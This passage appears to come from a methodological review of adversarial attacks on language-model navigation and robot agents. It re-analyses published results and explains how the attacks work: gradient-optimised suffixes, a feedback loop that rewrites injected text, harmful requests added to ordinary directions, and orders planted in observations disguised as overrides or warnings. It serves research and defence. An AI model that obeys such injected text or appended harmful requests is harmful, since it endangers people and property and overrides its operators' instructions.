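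An edit that targets one corner has the opposite effect. Suppose a swap reduces accuracy at one corner from 90% to 30% and leaves the other four at 90%. Average accuracy is then 78%, which would give a completion rate of 29% under the simple formula, but the actual rate is $0.9^4 \times 0.3$, or 20%. A modest fall in average KPA can hide a very effective attack on a single corner, so it makes sense to report accuracy by corner as well, at least for the one the edited words describe.

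### What counts as a successful attack

The attack success rate (ASR) looks like the simplest of these measures:

$$ASR = \frac{\text{attacked runs that count as failures}}{\text{attacked runs}}$$

The problem is the numerator. If a failure is any run that misses the goal, VELMA-RBL has an "attack success rate" of about 55% on Map2Seq before anyone has attacked it. A better version considers only the routes that the agent completes with the unedited instruction:

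$$ASR_{\text{clean}} = \frac{\text{routes completed clean and failed under attack}}{\text{routes completed clean}}$$

Even this version needs a control if the agent's choices vary from run to run, because a second clean run would also fail on some routes that the first completed.

*PINA* sets its threshold for failure at a drop of five standard deviations in SPL, but doesn't state which runs the standard deviation comes from. One indoor agent in the paper has a clean SPL of 14.3 on a scale of 0 to 100, so most of its runs must score at or near zero while a few score high. The standard deviation across routes would then probably be around 30, and no run could fall by five times that much. The threshold makes more sense if the standard deviation describes how much the average SPL varies when the whole test is repeated. If that is 1 point, an attack has to push SPL below 9.3, and if it is 2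 points, below 4.3. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the cut-off would be negative and no attack could succeed.

For its outdoor agent, which always succeeds without an attack, *PINA* counts any deviation caused by the injection as a complete failure. The parallel run would therefore count as a failure under that rule but as a success under TC.

Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks*, sent 143,745 queries across eight evaluation settings and found that real-world applications were more vulnerable than those used in research. They didn't study navigation specifically, but their result is a reason to doubt that an attack success rate measured with one agent and one set of prompts applies to other agents and prompts.

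### Relative changes and floor effects

A fall in TC from 42.5% to 11.4% is an absolute change of 31.1 percentage points and a relative change of 73%:

$$\Delta_{\text{abs}} = TC_{\text{clean}} - TC_{\text{attack}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{rel}} = \frac{TC_{\text{clean}} - TC_{\text{attack}}}{TC_{\text{clean}}}$$

Wen and colleagues report those figures for VELMA-RBL on Map2Seq with suffixes made on LLaMA. For VELMA with plain LLaMA, TC falls from 1.0% to 0.1%, which is a larger relative change (90%) but an absolute change of only 0.9 points. If both tests used a full set of 800 routes, VELMA-RBL completed about 249 fewer routes under attack, and plain LLaMA about 7 fewer. Ranking the agents by relative change would make plain LLaMA look more vulnerable, even though it completed only 1.0% of routes without the attack.

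This is a floor effect, because TC can't fall below zero and the score of an agent that starts near zero can barely drop. The percentages are also unstable at such low scores. With 8 clean successes, one extra success or failure under attack moves the relative change by 12.5 points. Wen and colleagues recognise the difficulty and analyse the few-shot LLaMA agents by SPD and KPA instead, but the clean SPD of these agents is already close to the score for standing still. I'd put little weight on any result for an agent that completes only 1 or 2% of its routes.

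Relative changes also make errors harder to notice, because readers tend to remember the percentage and forget the two numbers behind it. For VELMA-GPT-3 on Touchdown, Wen and colleagues report a fall in KPA from 39.6% to 24.8%, which is a relative change of 37%, but they print 49.49%. That figure fits a clean KPA of 49.1%, the value Schumann and colleagues published. The printed changes in SPD and TC also fit Schumann and colleagues' clean values. For KPA this is worse than an arithmetic error, because the older figure includes the start and the target, while the attacked figure apparently covers only intersections. If so, part of the reported 49% comes from a change of definition.

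### How many routes are enough

Wen and colleagues tested their attack on LM-Nav on ten routes in each of two environments. In the larger one, successes fell from 8 to 3. Ten routes are too few to make this fall of 50 percentage points decisive. The 95% confidence intervals (by Wilson's method) overlap, at 49% to 94% for 8 successes in 10 and 11% to 60% for 3 in 10.

Fisher's exact test asks how often a split this uneven would arise if the edit had no effect. There were 11 successes in 20 runs. If chance alone decided which runs they fell in, the probability that exactly $k$ of them were clean runs would be

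$$P(k) = \binom{11}{k}\binom{9}{10-k} \bigg/ \binom{20}{10}$$

Adding the probabilities for $k = 8$, 9 and 10 gives 0.035. The equally extreme splits in the other direction add the same amount, so the two-sided p is about 0.07, above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The attack may well have worked, but we can't confidently rule out bad luck. The same percentages with 20 routes, 16 successes against 6, would give a p of about 0.004. In the smaller environment, where successes fell from 8 to 1, p is about 0.005 even with ten routes.

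Fisher's test treats the clean and attacked runs as unrelated. When both sets use the same routes, a paired comparison is better because it removes differences in difficulty between routes. Only routes whose outcome changed carry information. Let $b$ be the number that the agent completed clean but not under attack, and $c$ the number that it completed only under attack. If the edit had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, so for $b > c$ the exact version of McNemar's test gives

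$$p = 2 \sum_{k=0}^{c} \binom{b+c}{k} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

Suppose an agent completes 45 of 100 routes without an attack and 30 under attack. If 17 routes changed from success to failure and 2 changed the other way, p is below 0.001. If the counts were 35 and 20, p would be about 0.06. Both cases have the same totals, so readers can't do this calculation unless the tester publishes $b$ and $c$. Pairing wouldn't make the LM-Nav result statistically significant, because even its best case, $b = 5$ and $c = 0$, gives a p of 0.06.

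These tests account only for chance variation among routes and treat the suffix as fixed. But the search that produced the suffix draws candidates at random, and another search might return a stronger or weaker one. Running one suffix on 800 routes therefore gives a precise estimate of that suffix's effect but little information about the search method. Schumann and colleagues trained each fine-tuned agent three times with different random seeds, and the TC of VELMA-RBL on the Touchdown test routes had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across the three. Attack evaluations likewise need to run several independent searches and report a result for each.

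### Figures to report

A report on an edited-instruction test should give at least these figures:

- the number of routes, their dataset and split, and the number of runs per route
- completed routes as counts for the clean, control and attacked runs, with a confidence interval for each rate
- $b$ and $c$ for the clean and attacked runs on the same routes
- mean and median SPD, next to the average distance from start to goal
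- KPA, with the list of key points and the rule for those the agent never reached
- nDTW or another path measure, with its distance threshold and the reference path
- ASR, if used, with the exact rule for a failure and the rate that the same rule gives for clean runs
- absolute changes, with relative changes only beside the two numbers they come from
- the number of searches, the number of edits tried, and the result for every edit that the tester ran on the full set of routes

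## Results for edited instructions on Touchdown and Map2Seq

Wen and colleagues report SPD, KPA and TC for VELMA with and without a suffix, but no route counts, confidence intervals or controls. The insertion and swap results in the revised version of their paper remain unconfirmed, so this section uses only the confirmed figures from the first version. Those figures cover one kind of insertion, text added at the end, and are not direct evidence about swaps.

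### Agents, suffixes and settings

Wen and colleagues attacked six versions of VELMA. Four are few-shot agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, and the seven-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA and LLaMA-2. The other two, VELMA-FT and VELMA-RBL, are fine-tuned. The few-shot agents were given two solved routes drawn at random from the training data. Wen and colleagues don't state whether the clean and attacked runs used the same two routes. If they didn't, part of any difference between the runs could come from the examples.

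The gradient search was run on LLaMA and on Vicuna, and the resulting suffixes were added to the agents' prompts. GPT-4 was tested only on Touchdown and only with the LLaMA suffixes, because it was expensive to query. There were 21 attacked tests and 11 clean ones.

The description of the experiments omits the length of the suffixes, the number of search cycles, and whether the same suffix was used for all routes. The last omission matters most because fitting a new suffix to each prompt is a much stronger attack than adding the same one to all of them.

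All the routes come from the unseen split, but the results table doesn't specify whether they belong to its development or test part. Schumann and colleagues ran the GPT agents on the 800 development routes of each dataset. The route counts in this section assume that Wen and colleagues did the same for every agent, so that each route accounts for 0.125 percentage points of TC.

### Scores with and without a suffix

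Each cell gives the clean score, then the score with a LLaMA suffix, then the score with a Vicuna suffix.

| Agent | Dataset | SPD | KPA (%) | TC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VELMA with GPT-3.5 | Touchdown | 26.0 / 27.5 / 26.6 | 39.6 / 24.8 / 25.3 | 6.2 / 3.0 / 4.5 |
| VELMA with GPT-3.5 | Map2Seq | 21.3 / 23.7 / 23.9 | 46.2 / 28.5 / 37.5 | 7.5 / 3.5 / 4.5 |
| VELMA with GPT-4 | Touchdown | 21.8 / 22.2 / – | 38.7 / 17.8 / – | 10.0 / 3.8 / – |
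| VELMA with LLaMA | Touchdown | 36.7 / 38.4 / 41.5 | 37.5 / 13.8 / 16.2 | 1.1 / 0.4 / 0.5 |
| VELMA with LLaMA | Map2Seq | 35.4 / 39.9 / 37.8 | 30.0 / 16.9 / 18.7 | 1.0 / 0.1 / 0.3 |
| VELMA with LLaMA-2 | Touchdown | 43.0 / 45.0 / 44.3 | 36.9 / 15.6 / 16.3 | 1.9 / 0.5 / 0.7 |
| VELMA with LLaMA-2 | Map2Seq | 36.7 / 42.0 / 43.4 | 43.2 / 15.4 / 18.1 | 2.6 / 0.9 / 1.0 |
| VELMA-FT | Touchdown | 18.8 / 29.5 / 25.4 | 53.2 / 29.9 / 30.2 | 21.2 / 8.0 / 10.3 |
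| VELMA-FT | Map2Seq | 9.6 / 34.5 / 22.4 | 68.5 / 24.2 / 38.5 | 38.5 / 3.8 / 15.6 |
| VELMA-RBL | Touchdown | 15.6 / 28.9 / 21.0 | 55.1 / 14.9 / 32.5 | 24.5 / 3.9 / 11.2 |
| VELMA-RBL | Map2Seq | 9.1 / 21.2 / 27.0 | 70.2 / 29.5 / 32.5 | 42.5 / 11.4 / 11.5 |

All three measures got worse in all 21 tests. The fine-tuned agents lost the most completed routes, partly because they had completed the most before the attacks. With LLaMA suffixes, VELMA-RBL went from about 196 completed Touchdown routes to 31, and VELMA-FT went from about 308 completed Map2Seq routes to 30. Chance variation among routes is far too small to explain these drops. VELMA-FT also stopped an average of 34.5 edges from the goal, about as far away as if it had never moved.

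VELMA-RBL's training included recovery from its own mistakes, but the table gives no consistent sign that this protects an agent under attack. With the LLaMA suffixes, VELMA-RBL completed more routes than VELMA-FT on Map2Seq (11.4% compared with 3.8%) but fewer on Touchdown (3.9% compared with 8.0%).

The suffixes must also have made many runs that would have failed anyway end farther from the goal. VELMA-RBL's TC on Touchdown fell by 20.6 points while its average SPD rose by 13.3 edges. If only the newly failed runs had changed, they would have had to end about 65 edges from the goal, but a typical Touchdown route is roughly 350 metres long, or perhaps 35 edges.

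For GPT-4, the same calculation gives a very different answer, which seems inconsistent with its KPA. TC fell by 6.2 points but SPD rose by only 0.4, so if nothing else had changed, the newly failed runs would have ended only about seven edges from the goal. But KPA fell from 38.7% to 17.8%, and an agent that takes the wrong street at four corners out of five should finish well away from the goal.

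Early stops could explain both figures. An agent that stops partway along the correct street may be closer to the goal than one that wanders off, but it gets a low KPA if the tester counts the intersections it never reached as errors. Ten of the 21 attacked KPA scores are below 20%, the score expected from choosing randomly among the five moves at each intersection reached. Scores this low suggest that the agents repeated a useless move, such as "stop", or that unreached intersections counted as errors. Testers would be able to tell which from the stopping points in the run logs.

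### Checking the published percentages

Wen and colleagues print 63 percentage changes from the clean scores, one next to each attacked score. Recalculating them from the scores in the table reproduces 43 exactly, and two more differ by 0.02 points. The other 18 are wrong by more, and 16 of those fit clean scores that differ from the ones in the table.

| Agent, dataset and measure | Clean score in the table | Clean score that fits | LLaMA suffix: printed / recalculated | Vicuna suffix: printed / recalculated |
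|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Touchdown, SPD | 26.0 | 22.2 | +23.87% / +5.8% | +19.82% / +2.3% |
| GPT-3.5, Touchdown, KPA | 39.6 | 49.1 | −49.49% / −37.4% | −48.47% / −36.1% |
| GPT-3.5, Touchdown, TC | 6.2 | 6.8 | −55.88% / −51.6% | −33.82% / −27.4% |
| LLaMA, Touchdown, SPD | 36.7 | 35.2 | +9.09% / +4.6% | +17.90% / +13.1% |
| LLaMA, Touchdown, KPA | 37.5 | 44.7 | −69.13% / −63.2% | −63.76% / −56.8% |
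| LLaMA, Touchdown, TC | 1.1 | 1.3 | −69.23% / −63.6% | −61.54% / −54.5% |
| LLaMA, Map2Seq, SPD | 35.4 | 35.2 | +13.35% / +12.7% | +7.39% / +6.8% |
| LLaMA, Map2Seq, TC | 1.0 | 1.4 | −92.86% / −90.0% | −78.57% / −70.0% |

Wen and colleagues probably calculated the GPT-3.5 percentages from Schumann and colleagues' published clean scores, then replaced those scores with their own and forgot to update the percentages. Something similar may have happened with LLaMA, though the source of those older scores is unclear. In the LLaMA row for Map2Seq, the KPA percentage for the LLaMA suffix matches the printed clean score of 30.0, so they updated that row only partly.

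The two remaining errors look like slips. For VELMA with LLaMA on Map2Seq with the Vicuna suffix, the paper prints a KPA loss of 37.87%, but the loss calculated from the scores is 37.67%. For VELMA-RBL on Touchdown, it prints a KPA loss of 71.14%, but the scores give 73.0%. An attacked score of 15.9 instead of 14.9 would produce exactly 71.14%, so either the loss or the score could be the misprint. The paper's later table on a prompt-based defence repeats 14.9, but it gives 16.7 instead of 16.9 for the attacked KPA of VELMA with LLaMA on Map2Seq.

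None of these errors reverses a result, but the SPD figures for GPT-3.5 on Touchdown change considerably. SPD actually rises by 1.5 and 0.6 edges, not by the printed 24% and 20%, which suggest that the agent got badly lost. Wen and colleagues repeat the wrong percentages in their discussion of black-box attacks, so anyone who quotes it will overstate the harm to GPT-3.5.

The two papers' clean scores give some idea of how much SPD varies without an attack. On Touchdown, VELMA with GPT-3.5 had a clean SPD of 22.2 in Schumann and colleagues' runs and 26.0 in Wen and colleagues' runs, a difference of 3.8 edges, which is more than twice the effect of the LLaMA suffix. On Map2Seq the clean scores differ by 2.2 edges (19.1 and 21.3), and the suffix adds 2.4. The two groups may have used different releases of the model, and comparing runs within one group is fairer than comparing across groups.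 Even so, the SPD results for GPT-3.5 are weak evidence of harm. The TC results are stronger, because the clean TC scores differ by 0.6 and 1.7 points, while the LLaMA suffixes lowered TC by 3.2 and 4.0.

GPT-4's clean SPD and TC on Touchdown, by contrast, are identical in the two papers. Two separate runs of GPT-3.5 didn't agree on any score, so it would be surprising if two of GPT-4 matched on both to the decimal. Wen and colleagues may have reused the clean GPT-4 scores from the earlier runs to save money, although they would have needed the logs to compute KPA over intersections only. If they reused the scores, the clean and attacked runs may have used different releases of GPT-4, which could explain some of the fall from 10.0% to 3.8%.

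### How far the suffixes transferred

The table sorts the attacks by how closely the models are related, which the white-box and black-box labels used by Wen and colleagues don't show. It lists the drop in KPA for each attack, in percentage points. KPA is more useful here than TC because two of the agents complete almost no routes even without an attack.

| Relation between the two models | Attack | Touchdown | Map2Seq |
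|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights | LLaMA suffix on LLaMA | 23.7 | 13.1 |
| Agent fine-tuned from LLaMA | LLaMA suffix on VELMA-FT | 23.3 | 44.3 |
| Agent fine-tuned from LLaMA | LLaMA suffix on VELMA-RBL | 40.2 | 40.7 |
| Vicuna fine-tuned from the agent's model | Vicuna suffix on LLaMA | 21.3 | 11.3 |
| Both fine-tuned from LLaMA | Vicuna suffix on VELMA-FT | 23.0 | 30.0 |
| Both fine-tuned from LLaMA | Vicuna suffix on VELMA-RBL | 22.6 | 37.7 |
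| Separately trained model from Meta | LLaMA suffix on LLaMA-2 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Separately trained model from Meta | Vicuna suffix on LLaMA-2 | 20.6 | 25.1 |
| Unrelated | LLaMA suffix on GPT-3.5 | 14.8 | 17.7 |
| Unrelated | Vicuna suffix on GPT-3.5 | 14.3 | 8.7 |
| Unrelated | LLaMA suffix on GPT-4 | 20.9 | – |

The gradient-based attack did not stand out on plain LLaMA, the only model attacked with gradients from its own weights, although one would expect it to do the most damage there. On Touchdown, plain LLaMA's KPA fell by 23.7 points. This was the second-largest loss, but it was far below VELMA-RBL's 40.2 points and only slightly above the 20.9 points lost by GPT-4, which started from almost the same clean KPA as plain LLaMA. On Map2Seq, plain LLaMA lost fewer points than GPT-3.5 or LLaMA-2 did under the same kind of suffix. It had less to lose because it started lower, at 30.0%,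 but LLaMA-2 also lost a larger share of its score.

A suffix that harms an unrelated model about as much as the one it was optimized against is useful to an attacker who doesn't know which model an agent uses. But the harm may then come from having any strange string in the prompt, with the gradients contributing little.

The GPT agents are the best test of transfer. Assuming 800 routes, GPT-4 fell from about 80 completed routes to 30, and GPT-3.5 with LLaMA suffixes fell from about 50 to 24 on Touchdown and from 60 to 28 on Map2Seq. If we treat the clean and attacked runs as independent samples, p is about 0.002 for GPT-3.5 on Touchdown and below 0.001 for the other two results. With Vicuna suffixes, GPT-3.5 completed about 36 routes on each dataset. For these falls, p is about 0.01 on Map2Seq but 0.12 on Touchdown, so chance could explain the fall in TC on Touchdown. The accompanying fall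 in KPA from 39.6% to 25.3% is harder to attribute to chance, because each route contributes several decisions.

Black-box suffixes sometimes did as much harm as those labelled white-box. On Map2Seq, VELMA-RBL completed 11.4% of routes with LLaMA suffixes and 11.5% with Vicuna suffixes, a difference of one route in 800, and its SPD was worse with the Vicuna suffixes (27.0 compared with 21.2). On Touchdown, VELMA-FT's KPA was 29.9% with LLaMA suffixes and 30.2% with Vicuna suffixes. The Vicuna suffixes produced the higher SPD in four of the ten combinations of agent and dataset tested with both kinds.

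Still, the LLaMA suffixes led to lower KPA and TC in all ten combinations, though often only slightly, so they were probably somewhat stronger. The two combinations with GPT-3.5 follow the same pattern, so a close relationship to the target model can't fully explain the difference. The search on LLaMA may have gone better, and running several searches on each model would show whether it usually does.

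### Which explanations the missing control leaves open

Wen and colleagues didn't test suffixes of random tokens, so the drops in performance could come from the optimised choice of tokens or from the presence of any foreign text.

The second explanation is especially plausible for the fine-tuned agents. All of VELMA-FT's fine-tuning text follows the same template, in which a move always comes right after a step number. A suffix at the end of the prompt separates the number from the move, so even a harmless sentence there might confuse the model. VELMA-RBL has the same weakness. The few-shot agents haven't been trained on the template, but both of their solved examples follow it.

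If Wen and colleagues instead added the suffix to the instruction, as other passages of the paper suggest, the template around each move stayed intact. The added text would then be less disruptive, and the same drops in performance would be better evidence that the gradient search works. The results are hard to interpret without knowing where the suffix was.

Each kind of suffix is a rough control for the other. On Map2Seq, VELMA-FT lost 34.7 points of TC with LLaMA suffixes and 22.9 with Vicuna suffixes. If the suffixes were about equally long and in the same place, the extra 11.8 points must come from the particular tokens, which is decent evidence that a suffix's content matters for VELMA-FT. For VELMA-RBL, the extra loss was 7.3 points on Touchdown but only 0.1 on Map2Seq.

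The remaining 22.9 points could come from a weakness that LLaMA and Vicuna share, which both searches found, or from the mere presence of a suffix. The published table is compatible with both explanations. If random tokens in the same place lowered VELMA-FT's score by 20 points, the Vicuna search would have added only about 3 points to the drop, and most of its apparent transfer would not be real. If random tokens lowered the score by only 2 points, the search would account for nearly all of the 22.9 points.

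The robot gets lost in either case, but the distinction determines who can carry out the attack and affects what a fix should look like. If any junk text will do, an attacker needs neither an open model nor a gradient search, and a broken character encoding or a stray advertisement in the stored directions could cause the same failures by accident. Training an agent on prompts with random text might remove its dependence on the template, but would probably do less against optimised tokens.

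### The attack on LM-Nav

Wen and colleagues also added a suffix developed on LLaMA to the instructions of LM-Nav, a wheeled-robot system that uses GPT-3 only to list landmarks. They used the original test set-up of ten instructions in each of two outdoor environments.

| Environment | Success rate, clean | Success rate with the suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Larger | 0.8 | 0.3 |

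With so few routes, only the smaller environment's result is clearly beyond chance. Wen and colleagues also mapped one randomly selected route before and after the attack. They report that the attacked robots took substantially longer routes and failed to find the target.

LM-Nav's planning formula suggests how a suffix could cause this without affecting any decision about a turn. Suppose an instruction ends at a blue awning and GPT-3 extracts the suffix as a final landmark. The planner has to find a walk that passes every landmark in order, so the walk continues past the awning to whichever image CLIP scores as the best match for the false landmark. The robot travels farther and stops in the wrong place, even though all the genuine landmarks are still in the list.

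In that case, the suffix would succeed for a reason unrelated to the loss that produced it, and many other strings would work equally well. GPT-3 might also drop or reorder landmarks when given the suffix, which could either shorten or lengthen the route. Publishing the landmark lists that GPT-3 returned with and without the suffix would distinguish these cases, without the need for a robot. Until then, the LM-Nav result shows that appended text can disrupt a second type of navigation system, but it is poor evidence that a weakness in choosing moves transfers between models.

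### Repetitions and newer agents

There are no known independent repetitions of these experiments or tests of edited instructions on Touchdown or Map2Seq with a model from 2025 or 2026, though a dedicated search might find some. *PINA*, a later work on attacking navigation agents through text, uses other agents and a different method, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the figures for VELMA.

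Researchers still use the datasets and VELMA for tests without an attack. *Mem4Nav* tested a basic modular agent, VELMA and FLAME on both datasets, with and without the paper's memory system. FLAME works directly from street images. Repeating the attack on these agents would show whether a suffix still works when the model sees the images itself, and whether a memory of places helps the agent recover.

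Anyone who tried this would have to convert the measures first. *Mem4Nav* counts a run as complete only if the agent stops within 3 metres of the goal, and it gives SPD in metres. Under VELMA's rule, the agent may also stop at a neighbouring panorama, typically about ten metres away. An agent that always stopped one panorama short would complete every route under VELMA's rule and none under the 3-metre rule. Comparing attacked scores under one rule with clean scores under the other could therefore show a large fall in TC even if the suffix had no effect.

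## Attacks that need no access to the model

*PINA* rewrites its added text based on how a navigation agent responds, whereas Wen and colleagues needed gradients from an open model to make their suffixes.

The attacker in *PINA* still needs to know a lot about the target. They can add text to the agent's inputs but can't see the model's weights or the robot's low-level controllers. They also have a simulator that matches the target's overall architecture, input and output formats, and general behaviour. They make all their failed attempts in the simulator, so the target's owner sees only the finished text. Limiting how often strangers can query the real robot would therefore do little to stop them.

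### Rewriting text from feedback

The search starts with a first draft of the added text and repeats the following cycle.

1. Run the simulated agent with the current text and score the damage.
2. Keep the text if its score is the highest so far, and stop if the score passes a threshold.
3. Use a second language model to measure how the added text shifts word probabilities.
4. Turn both results into written advice, such as keeping influential words, replacing ineffective ones, adding distractions or reordering phrases.
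5. Rewrite the text according to the advice.

The damage score is a weighted sum,

$$S = \mathbf{w}^{\top} \mathcal{M}_{nav}$$

where $\mathcal{M}_{nav}$ holds trajectory length, final distance from the goal, success rate, and measures of path quality such as SPL. The weights $\mathbf{w}$ add up to one, but *PINA* doesn't list them. Success rate and SPL fall when an attack works, while the final distance rises. Anyone rebuilding the attack would therefore have to reverse some of the measures and put them all on a common scale before adding them.

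In the experiments, the simulated agent was NavGPT, an indoor agent that, like VELMA, describes its surroundings to a language model in words. It ran on GPT-3.5, and its training instructions were 100 random examples from R2R. The second language model was the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

This second model processes an instruction with and without the added text. The first of its two scores is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

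$$\bar{D}_{KL} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sum_{v} P^t_{\text{att}}(v)\,\log\frac{P^t_{\text{att}}(v)}{P^t_{\text{ori}}(v)}$$

$P^t_{\text{ori}}(v)$ and $P^t_{\text{att}}(v)$ are the probabilities of the word $v$ at position $t$ without and with the added text, and $L$ is the number of positions. The divergence is zero if the added text doesn't change the probabilities, and large if it makes unlikely words likely.

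The other score looks for individual positions with a large change:

$$\mathrm{Score}^t = |\Delta P^t_{\max}| + |\Delta H^t|$$

Here $\Delta P^t_{\max}$ is the change in the highest probability at that position. $\Delta H^t$ is the change in entropy, which is low when the model strongly favours one word and high when it spreads its probability over many. Positions that score above a threshold are the key tokens $\mathcal{K}$. The two scores then combine into

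$$D = \alpha\,\bar{D}_{KL} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal{K}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{K}} \mathrm{Score}^t$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$. The second term is zero if there are no key tokens.

An invented example with one position and three possible words shows why it helps to have both scores.

| | "left" | "right" | "stop" | Divergence | Key-token score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 80% | 10% | 10% | – | – |
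| With text A | 40% | 50% | 10% | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| With text B | 10% | 80% | 10% | 1.46 | 0 |

Text B changes a confident "left" into an equally confident "right", which an attacker might want. Its key-token score is still zero because the highest probability remains 80% and the spread is the same, but the divergence detects the change.

Both scores are only hints, since Llama 2 doesn't choose the agent's moves. The formulas also compare the two versions position by position, and *PINA* doesn't explain how to match the positions when the added text makes one version longer. The search uses only the damage score to select which text to keep.

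### PINA's results on three agents

The tests covered NavGPT with GPT-3.5, NavGPT with GPT-4, and an outdoor aerial agent by Balcı and colleagues. *PINA* compares its attack with four handwritten ones that follow the benchmark of Liu, Jia and colleagues. The simplest, called naive, only adds an order. The combined attack, which uses several tricks together, is the strongest of the four against the two NavGPT agents. Each cell below gives the score without an attack, with the combined attack, and with the text the search produced.

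| Agent | ASR | Navigation error | SPL | nDTW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NavGPT with GPT-3.5 | – / 50% / 75% | 8.49 / 8.68 / 8.76 | 14.30 / 10.00 / 3.56 | 37.95 / 36.20 / 29.96 |
| NavGPT with GPT-4 | – / 50% / 75% | 7.07 / 8.17 / 9.51 | 20.00 / 9.55 / 5.63 | 40.78 / 35.22 / 28.11 |
| Aerial agent | – / 84.2% / 100% | 0 / 33.99 / 81.55 | 0.60 / 0.26 / 0.01 | 1.00 / 0.02 / 0.01 |

SPL and nDTW are on a scale of 0 to 100 for NavGPT and 0 to 1 for the aerial agent. The abstract's "average ASR of 87.5%" is the mean of 75% and 100%, with the two NavGPT tests counted as one. The mean of all three tests is 83.3%.

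The ASR of 75% most plausibly means that the attack spoiled about three-quarters of the few routes that NavGPT with GPT-3.5 would otherwise have completed. The clean SPL of 14.3 indicates that the agent failed on most routes even without the attack, and the ASR probably leaves those routes out. Against NavGPT with GPT-4, the naive attack has an ASR of 0%, which would be impossible if every failed run counted, unless the agent had reached every goal by very long detours. The ASR also roughly follows the relative fall in SPL. With GPT-4, SPL fell by 5% under the naive attack, 52% under the combined attack and 72% under the optimised text, and the corresponding ASRs are 0%, 50% and 75%. The match is looser with GPT-3.5.

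This would also explain why the navigation error with GPT-3.5 rose only slightly, from 8.49 to 8.76. Most runs ended far from the goal with or without the attack. With GPT-4 the error rose by 35%, which is better evidence that the added text sent the agent farther off course.

*PINA* doesn't give the number of test cases. All the ASRs in its main table for NavGPT, and the one from a test of a reminder defence, are close to multiples of one-sixteenth, so there were probably 16 cases per attack. If so, the optimised text succeeded in 12 cases and the combined attack in 8, a difference with a p of 0.27 on Fisher's exact test. Even if the optimised text succeeded in every case where the combined attack did, a paired test would give 0.125. We therefore can't be confident that the search improves on the best handwritten attack, though it lowered SPL and nDTW further on both NavGPT agents. On GPT-4,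 the naive attack, which simply adds an order, succeeded in no cases against the optimised text's 12, a difference far too large to be chance, so the wording mattered.

The case for the second language model is weaker. *PINA* repeated the search without it on NavGPT with GPT-3.5, and then with one of its two scores at a time.

| Scores used | ASR | Navigation error | SPL | nDTW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
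| Neither | 69.25% | 8.92 | 6.12 | 35.27 |
| Divergence | 72.90% | 8.72 | 7.18 | 36.07 |
| Key tokens | 72.90% | 8.86 | 5.76 | 34.90 |
| Both | 75.00% | 8.76 | 3.56 | 29.96 |

Without either score, the attack kept most of its ASR and produced the largest navigation error of the four variants. Adding only the divergence weakened the attack by SPL and nDTW. Using both scores lowered SPL and nDTW the most, but one search run per variant isn't enough to attribute that to the scores, because another run might return a better or worse text. Most of the harm seems to come from repeatedly rewriting the text and testing it on the simulated agent.

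The result for GPT-3.5 doesn't show transfer, because the simulated agent and the target were the same. The other two results do, since *PINA* optimised the text on NavGPT with GPT-3.5. However, the aerial agent was easy to disrupt. Even the naive attack had an ASR of 62.5%, under a rule that counts any deviation as a failure. The aerial agent is also very different from VELMA, which chooses streets from panoramas, so its 100% ASR can't be used to estimate VELMA's.

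### Harmful requests added to ordinary directions

An attacker can also keep the route unchanged and add a request for the agent to do something harmful along the way. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BadNAVer*, wrote 200 such requests, which involved physical harm, invasions of privacy, property damage or misleading behaviour. They gave the requests to MapGPT, an indoor agent in which a multimodal model chooses moves from images, and edited the images to show the people and objects mentioned in the requests.

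The agent received each request in three forms. Across five models, the average success rate was 91.9% when the request came alone instead of directions, 69.8% when it followed a passage designed to get past the model's safety rules, and 92.6% when it came at the end of ordinary directions. The "over 90%" in the abstract therefore holds for two of the three forms.

A harmful request succeeds when the agent follows its instruction exactly, whereas a suffix attack succeeds when the agent stops following its instruction correctly. Making a model better at following instructions might therefore protect it against suffix attacks but expose it to harmful requests. Lyu and colleagues found some evidence of this when they compared model sizes. The larger version of InternVL3 complied with 91.0% of the harmful requests placed at the end of ordinary directions, compared with 81.5% for the smaller version.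 For Qwen2.5-VL, the figures were 94.3% and 79.8%.

The attacker here can also be the person giving the directions, who may well want the agent to do something it should refuse.

Hiding the request among ordinary directions made little difference on average, because the models usually complied with the request on its own too. The experiment is therefore better evidence that navigation agents rarely refuse than that hiding the request works. The passages meant to defeat the safety rules lowered compliance, probably because the models detected them.

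Lyu and colleagues report no route measures, so we don't know how often an agent finished the ordinary directions first. An agent that finished them and then left to carry out the added request would fail on TC but count as a success under the oracle rate, which accepts any run that comes near the goal. Two human experts checked 150 samples of the agents' written reasoning, but an agent may state an intention without completing the movement. A physical robot complied in all 15 trials with InternVL3 and in 11 of 15 with Gemini 2.0. With Gemini, only 2 of the 5 requests added to ordinary directions worked, compared with 92.5% in simulation.

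### Orders that arrive as observations

An attacker who can't edit the directions may still be able to put text into the agent's observations. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, compared the two methods in a simulated kitchen, where robots running on GPT-4o-mini had to put food in a fridge or slice it. They added the attack text either to the end of the task or to the end of one robot's observations, as if its camera had captured a notice. The robots did household tasks rather than following routes, but their prompt, like VELMA's, contained a task in words, observations and a record of progress.

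The attacker's main goal was for the robot to break two objects. ASR here means the share of the attacker's steps that the simulator recorded as done, so an ASR of 0.50 can mean that the robot broke one of the two objects in every run. Each figure in the table comes from five runs with a single robot.

| How the added text presents the order | ASR, in the task | ASR, in the observations |
|---|---|---|
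| As a plain order | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| As an official override | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| As a warning about the objects | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| In the format of robot commands | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The plain order was less effective as an observation, which suggests that the model partly distinguished its task from what it observed. The other three worked about equally well in both places. A defence that relies on the model to treat observations as information rather than instructions may therefore stop only crude attacks.

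A fifth version falsely claimed that the fridge was faulty and named another place for the food. The robot rarely put the food there, but it put nothing in the fridge in any of the ten runs. A similar claim that a road is closed might stop a navigation agent without persuading it to take a particular detour.

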